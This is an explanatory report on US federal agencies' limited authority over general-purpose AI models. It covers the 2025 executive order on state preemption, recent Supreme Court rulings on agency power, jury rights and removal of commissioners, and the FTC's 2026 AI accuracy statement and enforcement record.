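# Which US Federal Agency Has Authority over General-Purpose AI Models

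## What it means for an agency to have authority over an AI model

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of tasks, and companies build them into many products. As of December 2026, no US federal agency has a general mandate over such models. Congress has passed no law that lets an agency license a model, test it without the developer's consent, or supervise it after release.

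Many agencies, however, have authority over some uses of a model or some of its developer's conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against a developer that misleads its customers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep an unsafe medical device off the market, including one that runs a language model. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone calls, the banking agencies examine lenders, and the Department of Commerce controls exports of advanced AI chips. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes that people commit with AI. In November 2026 it created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

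On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and "super intelligence" began to appear in the names of offices. Days later, Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests models, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Nearly everything written about it before the change uses the older name.

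### Where an agency's power comes from

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The statute sets whom the agency covers, what it may require of them, and what penalties it may seek. Jurisdiction is the set of companies, products and conduct that a statute lets an agency regulate. An agency can have wide jurisdiction but weak powers. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers most US businesses, including AI developers, and forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices. It does not let the FTC require a safety test before a product goes on sale, and for a first violation the agency can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys. When a company disputes an agency's reading of its statute, the courts decide, and since 2024 they have been less willing to defer to the agency.

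The ways an agency can act within its jurisdiction vary widely in force. In rulemaking, an agency uses a power granted by statute to issue general rules. It publishes a draft, takes public comments, responds to them and issues a final rule, which binds every company in the class it covers unless a court strikes it down. This is slow, but companies learn their duties in advance. In case-by-case enforcement, the agency investigates one company and alleges that it broke a statute or a rule. If the agency wins or settles, the resulting order binds only that company, and other companies have to infer their own duties from it.

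Guidance is an agency's public account of how it interprets the law it enforces. It is not binding by itself. If a company ignores it, the agency still has to bring a case and prove that the company violated the statute. The FTC presented its proposed 2026 statement on AI accuracy "as guidance rather than a rule," according to the law firm Steptoe. Companies often comply with guidance anyway because it shows them whom the agency is thinking of suing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the statement partly for this reason. EFF (2026) argued that vague guidance sets up "jawboning," in which officials pressure companies informally and no court ever rules on whether they may.

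An agency needs the least power to make voluntary agreements. On May 5, 2026, the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, before release, according to a client alert from the accounting firm EY. A developer can withdraw from such an agreement without breaking any statute. Trump made pre-release review more formal in an executive order that June, but the order includes a line, quoted by the news outlet NOTUS, that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The administration prefers this approach. When the White House presented an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry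 accord* (Robles, 2026).

Even so, a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments, and to check that they match what the company is telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. One reason is that breaking a public promise gives the FTC or a state the beginnings of a deception case.

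### One model, three uses

An agency's authority over an AI model depends largely on whether it is dealing with the model's developer or a deployer. A developer trains and releases a model, while a deployer uses it in a product it sells or in decisions it makes about people. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own model. Lawmakers already make this distinction. Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination," SB24-205, imposed duties on "developers" and "deployers," as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House released in June 2026, would stop states from regulating model development for three years but let them regulate deployment and use.

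Federal agencies mostly meet AI on the deployer's side. Suppose that three customers license the same model from the same developer:

- A manufacturer builds it into software that flags possible tumors on scans. The software is a medical device, so the FDA can require the manufacturer to show that it is safe and effective for that purpose.
- A bank uses it to help decide who gets a loan. Fair lending law forbids the bank to discriminate and obliges it to give rejected applicants its reasons, and the banking agencies can hold the bank to this whatever software it bought.
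- A telemarketer has it talk to people on the phone. The FCC's robocall rules reach AI-generated voices, and the duty to follow them falls on the caller. Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) describes a conservative group's request to loosen those rules for political calls.

Suppose the model states guesses as facts in all three places. The FDA could press the manufacturer, the bank's examiners could press the bank, and the FCC could fine the caller if the calls broke its rules. None of them could simply order the developer to retrain the model, and none would be well placed to notice that the three problems had the same cause. However, the FDA might have authority over the developer if the developer marketed the model itself for diagnosis, and the FTC might if the developer lied about the model's reliability.

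Regulating a model means placing duties on its developer that apply whatever the model ends up doing, such as testing it before release, protecting it from theft, or reporting serious incidents. Regulating its use means placing duties on whoever performs a particular task with it. Regulating use is enough for many harms, and it draws on existing expertise, since the FDA knows far more about diagnosis than a new AI regulator would. But it works poorly for dangers that come from the model's general abilities. If a model is good at breaking into computers, the relevant deployer may be a criminal, and the harm may even occur during testing, before anyone has deployed the model.

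Three measures help in judging which agency, if any, should do more. Authority is the power a statute gives an agency to make developers do something. Expertise is the staff, equipment and access it needs to judge a model. Capture risk is the chance that its decisions will favor the interests of the industry it regulates. An agency can do well on one measure and badly on another. CAISI tests frontier models but cannot compel a company to hand one over, so it depends on developers' goodwill and has a reason not to annoy them. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the office's "capacity and independence," which roughly correspond to expertise and freedom from capture.

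### The executive order of December 11, 2025

If Congress has not given any agency authority over AI models, the president can tell the agencies he directs what to work on and by when, but he cannot add to the powers Congress gave them. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, is a good test of this limit because it had the ambitious goal of stopping states from regulating AI in ways he considered harmful. He complained of a patchwork of 50 regimes, of state laws that reach beyond state borders, and of the Colorado law, which he said might force models to give false results. He wanted a single "minimally burdensome" national standard, and he wanted his administration to check the states until Congress enacted one.

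Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it usually comes from Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while also reducing federal regulation of them. Courts can also find a state law preempted because it conflicts with a federal statute or with a binding rule that an agency had the power to issue. A president's statement of policy does not preempt state law. According to *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, an analysis on the legal site JD Supra, the order rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution and not on any act of Congress, so state law stands until a court blocks it. Section 9 of the order, in standard wording, preserves the "authority granted by law" to each agency. Every task Trump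 assigned therefore had to rest on a power the agency already held.

The Justice Department had the easiest task because it can already go to court. The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The department's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created it on January 9, 2026, within the deadline. It is separate from the task force on AI misuse from November. The memo repeats the order's grounds for suing, which are that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The preemption ground is weaker than it looks because no agency has a general mandate over AI models, so there are few federal regulations about them for a state law to conflict with.

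The task force's first success came in Colorado, whose law was the only one Trump had singled out (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit about two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later, according to Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). The legislature then repealed the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that federal officials were still citing it.

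This is weak evidence for the administration's wider strategy. The state had agreed to back down before the court acted, and the department's complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause, so it did not depend on any agency having power over AI. Jung adds that the department had the help of a private plaintiff and will have a harder time when it sues alone.

The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list was to include any law that makes models alter "truthful outputs" or forces companies into unconstitutional disclosures. By the same date, the department was to issue a notice cutting off the listed states from part of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund for internet access. S&P Global estimated spending on the networks themselves at roughly $21 billion, leaving about half the fund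 potentially at stake. But Congress created the fund and set its terms, and Trump could only tell Commerce to withhold the money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." He also told every agency to consider putting similar conditions on its discretionary grants.

Commerce had published neither document by June 22, when Jung took stock, and there is no sign that it has done so since.

Trump told the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, to open a proceeding to consider a national standard for what developers must report and disclose about their AI models, which would override any state laws that conflicted with it. Of all the tasks, this one came closest to imposing a federal duty on developers regarding their models. It was also the most tentative, because Trump asked only for a proceeding, and the 90-day clock would start only when Commerce published its list. Commerce's delay left the FCC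 "in limbo," as Jung put it in his June article for WLF. Carr, when asked whether Congress or the agencies had the power to preempt state law, said that the order called for a proceeding and that "we're open-minded on where that goes," according to FedScoop. California's attorney general and 23 others had already opposed the idea in a letter, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

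The FTC was supposed to issue a policy statement by March 11 explaining when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. It missed the deadline. On July 1 it released a proposed version, which it had approved 2–0, and opened it for comment until the end of the month. EFF replied that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left alone.

Trump asked two of his advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. They were not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers, or a state's own purchases and use of AI. The White House released its framework in March 2026, but Congress has not enacted it. Jung saw the framework as a sensible change of strategy, because lawsuits challenge one law at a time and only Congress can preempt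 broadly.

States have continued to pass AI laws, with 29 enacting them by the middle of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). It adds that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states legislating, even if it did not greatly reduce the number of laws. California, New York and Illinois have gone furthest on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) reports that all three have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. No federal agency has a general power to impose such duties on developers.

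## How the Supreme Court has narrowed what agencies may claim

An agency that wanted to impose duties on model developers today would have to rely on a statute that Congress passed before such models existed. Some of these statutes are broad enough to make this plausible, but developers could sue, and a judge would then have to decide whether the statute grants that power. Between 2024 and 2026 the Supreme Court changed how judges make this decision, how agencies collect fines, and how much control the president has over commissions that Congress meant to be independent.

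### From deference to independent judgment

For forty years, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The case concerned the Clean Air Act, which required companies to get a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of pollution. Congress had not made clear whether a source was a whole plant or a single piece of equipment, such as a boiler. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to count a whole plant as one source, so a company could replace a boiler without a permit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise.

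The Court upheld the EPA's reading and gave judges a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, Congress's answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge asked whether the agency's reading was permissible and, if so, had to accept it, even if he or she would have read the statute differently. Lawyers call this rule Chevron deference. The Court reasoned that agencies know their subjects better than judges do and that they work for an elected president.

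In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Court applied the same deference to an agency's reading of its own jurisdiction. Congress had told local governments to rule on applications for cell towers within a "reasonable period of time." The FCC announced that this normally meant 90 days for adding equipment to an existing tower and 150 days for other applications. Arlington and San Antonio, Texas, objected that the FCC had no power to interpret that part of the statute. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, saw no workable line between an agency's reading of its jurisdiction and its other readings, because the question in both cases is whether the agency has stayed within its statute. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought a court should first decide for itself whether Congress had given the agency power over the question. Under the majority's rule, courts would have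 deferred to an agency's reasonable claim that an ambiguous statute gave it authority over AI models.

Roberts's view prevailed eleven years later in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024). The National Marine Fisheries Service could require fishing boats to carry observers, and it decided that some herring boat owners also had to pay them, at up to about $710 a day. The statute did not settle who should pay on those boats. Instead of deferring to the agency, the Court overruled *Chevron* by 6 to 3. Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law." Judges must now find the best reading of a statute instead of accepting an agency's merely permissible one.

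Judges may still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute, depending on how thorough, consistent and well argued it is, but they need not follow it if it fails to persuade them. This standard dates from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Congress can also give an agency discretion, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate." Judges then decide what limits Congress set, and they respect the agency's choices within those limits if the agency explains them reasonably. The Court also left in place its earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*.

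Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that Congress cannot write complete regulatory statutes, and that filling the gaps often takes technical knowledge. She accused the majority of making itself the country's "administrative czar." At oral argument, she had used AI as her example, saying that any AI law would have gaps because Congress could hardly see a week ahead on the subject. She thought Congress would want an agency to fill those gaps.

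The change soon affected rulings in the lower courts. In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the FCC's net neutrality rules, and in March a trial judge in Texas rejected the FDA's claim that laboratory-developed tests are medical devices.

### The major questions doctrine

*Loper Bright* covers ordinary disputes over what a statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance also needs clear authorization from Congress.

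The Supreme Court applied the idea behind the major questions doctrine before it used that name. In 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Its statute covers products intended to affect "the structure or any function of the body," and nicotine plainly affects the body, so the agency restricted sales and advertising to minors. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Court rejected the claim by 5 to 4. The majority reasoned that because the FDA had found cigarettes dangerous, its own statute would have required it to ban them. Yet Congress had passed six laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on the market, and the FDA itself had denied for decades that it had this power. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor concluded that Congress would not have delegated so important a decision so indirectly. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009.

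In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a majority of the Court adopted the major questions doctrine by name for the first time. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to base certain limits on the "best system of emission reduction." The agency had usually taken this to mean equipment and practices at individual plants. In 2015 it set limits that in practice required power companies to shift generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held, 6 to 3, that the EPA needed clearer authorization than that phrase to make a change of this size. It also pointed out that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar programs.

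The latest major case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), concerned the president's own powers. On February 20, six justices struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. That statute lets the president "regulate" importation in an emergency, but the majority held that this does not include the power to tax. The tariffs had brought in more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

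The case added less to the major questions doctrine than its size suggests, because only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine. In that part, Roberts refused to make exceptions for emergency statutes or for tariffs' effects on foreign affairs, writing that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and saw no need for a special rule. Ronald Levin, a law professor writing in The Regulatory Review, concludes that the doctrine may matter less than it used to. He notes that nothing in the opinion suggests Roberts would have decided differently without it, and that Barrett now treats it as a way of reading statutes in context.

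In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity finds that at least five justices, and probably six, would apply the major questions doctrine only when the claimed power is new, transforms the agency's role, and has great economic and political significance. He also finds a majority for Barrett's view that the doctrine helps judges find the best reading of a statute, rather than Gorsuch's stricter view that judges should demand unusually explicit wording.

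Neither reading helps an AI regulator much. The three dissenters, Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh, voted to uphold the tariffs largely because they concerned foreign affairs. They accept the major questions doctrine for domestic rules, and Sarinsky reads Kavanaugh's dissent as applying it to any executive action of major significance. With Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, six justices might apply the doctrine to a domestic rule on AI models, though Barrett's version may change few results.

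### A testing rule in court

Suppose a developer challenged in court an FTC rule that barred companies from releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until they had tested it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and sent the agency the results. The FTC would rely on its power to make rules against "unfair" business practices, a term Congress put in the statute in 1938, and would argue that releasing an untested frontier model is unfair.

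The judge would first ask whether the FTC can make rules of this kind. It can, because Congress lets it define unfair practices "with specificity" and add requirements that help prevent them. CAISI would fail at this point because it cannot issue binding rules.

Then the judge would have to decide what "unfair" means. Since 1994 the statute has limited the term to practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC would have a respectable argument, because it has long treated careless data security as unfair even though hackers do the damage, and a federal appeals court accepted that theory in 2015. The developer would answer that an untested model may be perfectly safe, and that the victims of a cyberattack are often not the developer's customers. Before 2024 the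 FTC would have needed only a permissible reading, but now the judge would choose the better one and would probably give the FTC's view little weight because the agency had never read its statute this way before.

If the judge agreed with the FTC on that point, *Loper Bright* would then help the agency. Congress expressly asked the FTC to define unfair practices, so the judge should respect its choice of tests and compute threshold if it had supported them with evidence and answered the objections in public comments. The judge could reject a threshold copied from a bill without explanation.

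But the rule would probably not survive the major questions doctrine. It would be new, since the FTC has never required companies to clear a product's safety with it before release. It would also transform the agency's role, because the FTC mostly pursues companies after they have done something wrong, and the rule would let it decide whether a model could be released at all. To show the rule's significance, developers could quote the White House on how much depends on AI. The FTC would then need clear authorization for pre-release testing, and the word "unfair" falls far short of that. Developers' lawyers would add that Congress has considered bills on frontier models without passing them, an argument that succeeded against both the FDA and the EPA.

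The FTC has already lost a case like this. In 2024 it tried to ban nearly all noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival, under a neighboring part of its statute. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, and the agency later dropped its appeal.

A more modest rule, requiring developers to have test results supporting any safety claim they publish, would have better prospects. It would follow the model of an FTC rule that since 1979 has required makers of home insulation to test how well it insulates and to tell buyers the result. However, developers that published no safety claims would not have to run any tests.

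### Fines and the right to a jury

If a rule survives, the agency still has to be able to punish a company that ignores it. Many agencies used to do this in their own proceedings, with an agency official as judge, but the Court restricted the practice in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined an investment manager for fraud without going to court. The Court held, 6 to 3, that he had a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which covers the kinds of lawsuits that common-law courts used to hear. The main reason was that the fine was meant to punish, and common-law courts were the ones that imposed such penalties. The claim also closely resembled an ordinary fraud suit. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling threatened more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

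The damage was smaller than she feared, at least for the FCC. In 2024 the FCC fined the major phone carriers for failing to protect customers' location data, including $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. Both companies paid and then challenged the fines, relying on *Jarkesy*. On June 4, 2026, the Court upheld the FCC's system of fines by 8 to 1. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) described this decision and another issued that day as favorable to regulators.

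The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the SEC could collect its fines immediately, for instance by taking money from a person's wages, while an FCC fine does not bind the company. If the company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the case from the beginning before a jury. Until then, no interest accrues, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. Roberts found no violation because the company gets a full trial before it has to pay anything.

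Congress could copy this design in an AI statute. An agency with technical staff would investigate the developer, set out its findings and propose a fine, and the developer could insist on a jury. The design has two drawbacks. Now that companies know these fines are not binding, more may refuse to pay. And if the agency cannot sue on its own behalf, the Justice Department decides which cases go forward, so a developer on good terms with the administration might never face trial. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could avoid the second problem by letting the agency bring its own lawsuits.

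*Jarkesy* may also apply to less of AI regulation than it first appears to. A claim that a developer lied about its model closely resembles the fraud claims in that case. But a duty to report test results has no obvious common-law counterpart, and the Court has previously let agencies penalize violations of such purely statutory duties without a jury. An order to stop releasing a model would be closer to an injunction, for which courts historically used no jury. How far these exceptions extend after *Jarkesy* is not settled.

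### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the independent agencies

People who want an expert body to oversee AI often want an independent agency, such as the FTC or FCC. These commissions sit outside the cabinet departments, and Congress tried to protect their members from dismissal at will. The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. By statute, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the original test of whether Congress could protect commissioners in this way.

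In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that the president needs subordinates to carry out the laws and can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. He found support in the debates of the First Congress in 1789 and in a 1926 ruling about a dismissed postmaster. In 1935 the Court had avoided applying the 1926 ruling to the FTC by describing the agency's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts rejected that description because, in his view,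 the FTC is executing the law when it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies under about 80 statutes. He also denied that protecting an agency from the president makes it nonpolitical, since he thought this often just gives Congress more influence over it.

Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and presidents had been building agencies this way for well over a century. She argued that accountability to the president is one constitutional value among several, including stability and impartial administration. Without protection from dismissal, the other safeguards lose much of their force. For example, a president can defeat the rule on party balance by firing everyone from the other party. The FTC had two commissioners left by the time of the ruling, and two days later they approved its proposed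 statement on AI accuracy 2–0, with no Democrat taking part.

The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by 5 to 4, the Court held that the president may remove a Fed governor only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept free of presidential control. Sotomayor agreed with the result but asked in *Slaughter* why only monetary policy should qualify, and what happens if Congress gives the Fed functions that those early banks never had. An AI regulator has no counterpart from the 1790s, so placing one inside the Fed would severely test the exception.

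The Court in *Slaughter* decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. This takes away most of the reason for preferring a commission to a cabinet department as the overseer of AI models, which was that commissioners could rule against a developer with friends in the White House and keep their jobs. They can no longer count on that, and such political influence is itself a form of regulatory capture.

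These commissions have lost real independence, though it is easy to exaggerate how independent they were. Gorsuch, concurring in *Slaughter*, recalls that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. President Franklin Roosevelt fired him, and he died before the Court ruled, so his estate received only back pay. The protection from removal that the Court upheld could shield commissioners friendly to industry as well as those critical of it.

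Congress still has some ways to protect a commission from political pressure. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which would stop a commission from acting with too few members, and supermajority voting rules, which would require some support from the minority party. Either would slow the commission down, and a president who wanted no regulation could prevent a quorum by leaving seats empty.

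Congress may also be able to create an independent body without enforcement power. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and he contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform. The leaders of a body that studied frontier models and reported to Congress might therefore keep their protection from dismissal. Such a body would resemble CAISI with secure leadership, and developers could likewise decline to cooperate with it. The Court has not said whether such a body could demand access to a model without exercising executive power.

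### Whether the limits protect voters or disable regulators

Defenders of these rulings say that they return decisions to people whom voters can remove. Congress can pass a law requiring developers to test models before release, and its members can defend their votes at the next election. Defenders also object that under *Chevron* each administration could adopt its own permissible reading of the same statute. The FCC, for example, reversed itself on net neutrality with every change of party in the White House. A testing rule based on a creative reading of the FTC Act would probably last only until the next president appointed new commissioners.

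These limits also apply to officials who want less regulation. If the FCC tried to preempt state AI laws under its existing statute, as Trump's December 2025 order invited it to consider, a judge would decide whether Congress gave it that power without deferring to the agency's view. The states could also raise the major questions doctrine, since displacing the AI laws of dozens of states would be a significant step.

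Critics reply that Congress is too slow for this to work. Thirteen years passed between the FDA's tobacco rule and the statute that gave it the power to regulate tobacco. Cigarettes changed little in that time, but a law written for one year's AI models may fit the next year's badly, and the officials best placed to notice will have little freedom to adapt it. Kagan's point about gaps applies especially to AI. Court rulings are also not always predictable. Sarinsky observes that in the tariff case, most of the justices friendliest to the major questions doctrine voted for the president, while its critics voted against him.

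The critics are right that no agency can safely build a testing regime for frontier models on its current statutes. But their objection is weaker against a new law, because *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate flexibility if it does so openly. Congress could explicitly require pre-release tests, tell a named agency to define which models are covered, and let it update that definition as training methods change. A company could still contest particular choices, but it would struggle to argue that Congress had not considered the question.

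After *Slaughter*, though, Congress would in effect be giving that flexibility to the president. Gorsuch warned that such power is hard to take back, because a simple majority can delegate it, but the president can veto a bill to reclaim it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Members of Congress who distrust a current or future president therefore have a reason to write narrow, detailed duties into an AI statute, but detailed duties go out of date fastest.

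## The Federal Trade Commission and its 2026 statement on AI accuracy

Under current law, the FTC has authority over more AI developers than any other federal agency, because Section 5 of the FTC Act covers nearly every kind of business. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has been wary of using that authority. He told lawmakers in April 2026 that the FTC should not be an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Less than three months later, though, the FTC proposed a policy on how developers may tune their models' answers, and in September an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

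### Deception, unfairness and the exempt industries

The FTC has used the same test for deception since 1983. A company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any particular customer lost money. The claim can also be implied. A company that sells a chatbot as a math tutor implies that the chatbot usually gets the math right, even without saying so in an advertisement.

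Companies also need evidence for factual claims before they make them. If a developer advertises that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with malware, it must already have tests that support the number. Without those tests, it has broken the law even if the number later turns out to be right.

The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no false claim. It must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Lost money and damaged health count as substantial, and so can a small loss spread over many people, but the FTC rarely relies on distress alone. An injury is hard to avoid when the company hides the risk or when the victims never dealt with the company. With a general-purpose model, the hardest part to show is that the benefits do not outweigh the injury, because a model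 that helps swindlers write fraudulent letters also helps millions of people with legitimate writing.

Section 5 exempts banks, federal credit unions, airlines and common carriers such as phone companies because other agencies supervise them. Most nonprofits are also exempt because the Act covers only corporations that do business for their own profit or their members' profit. If a bank uses a model to screen loan applicants, the FTC cannot sue the bank, but it can sue a software company that misled the bank about the model. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that a phone company is exempt only when it acts as a common carrier, so Section 5 probably covers an AI assistant that a carrier sells as a separate product.

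The nonprofit exemption leaves a larger gap for AI. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, trains language models and gives them away, and the FTC would have trouble suing it over a careless release. OpenAI began as a nonprofit but now sells its products through a for-profit company, which Section 5 covers.

### Orders, information demands and rules

Most FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company doesn't admit that it broke the law but accepts duties that usually last 20 years. If the company violates the order, the FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

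A first violation usually brings no penalty, so the FTC used to ask courts to order refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's most common way of obtaining them. A trial court had ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies misled borrowers about the cost of short-term online loans, to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that order because the provision the FTC had relied on, Section 13(b), mentions only injunctions.

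The FTC can still get refunds under Section 19, but it must either show that the company broke a specific rule or complete an administrative case and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Such knowledge is hard to prove for a new kind of claim, such as a statement about how well a model resists misuse. A developer might therefore face little more than legal fees and brief bad publicity for its first deceptive safety claim.

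Under Section 6(b), the FTC can order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect a violation. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic about the cloud companies' investments in AI developers. The White House budget office must clear a demand to ten or more companies, which is one reason the FTC often sends fewer. Section 6(b) would be a good way to find out how developers test frontier models, but it does not let the FTC make them test differently.

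To set duties for a whole industry, the FTC must use the procedure in the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, which is slower than ordinary rulemaking. The agency has to publish an early notice and send it to Congress, show that the practice is widespread, analyze the costs and benefits of its proposal, and hold a hearing at which opponents can cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. Congress tightened the procedure in 1980, after the FTC had tried to restrict television advertising of sugary foods to children. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), *The Washington Post*'s editorial board, which did not usually oppose regulation, mocked the agency as a "great national nanny."

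The procedure is still usable when few companies object. The FTC took about 26 months to make a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, finishing in February 2024. At the same time, it proposed extending the rule to companies, including AI platforms, that have reason to know scammers are using their products. But its rule on unfair terms in consumer loans, which lenders fought, took from 1975 to 1984. Developers would probably fight a rule on frontier models, and even 26 months is long enough for them to release and replace several generations of models.

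### The FTC's record on AI

The FTC's harshest remedy in AI cases has been to make a company delete its models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used some of its customers' pictures to train facial recognition software that it sold to other businesses. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the photos and every model built with them. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar term in 2022 over data from a weight-loss app for children. The drugstore chain Rite Aid did so in 2023, after its cameras wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

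Deleting a model would cost a frontier developer far more than any fine the FTC could seek. However, the FTC has justified deletion by reasoning that a company should not keep what it made from data it had no right to use. That reasoning does not apply to a model trained on lawful data but released carelessly. These companies also agreed to delete their models in settlements, so their cases did not test whether the FTC could force a developer to delete one.

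Most of the other cases concern advertising. In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's, agreed to pay $193,000. Three of the other companies had promised customers easy income from AI-run online stores. The FTC has continued to bring such cases under Ferguson. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate, though a test on general text found 53 percent. The advocacy groups EFF, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future point out in a joint comment that each of these cases is about what a company told its customers a product could do. The cases are legally sound and fairly easy, and the defendants were small companies selling a particular use of AI.

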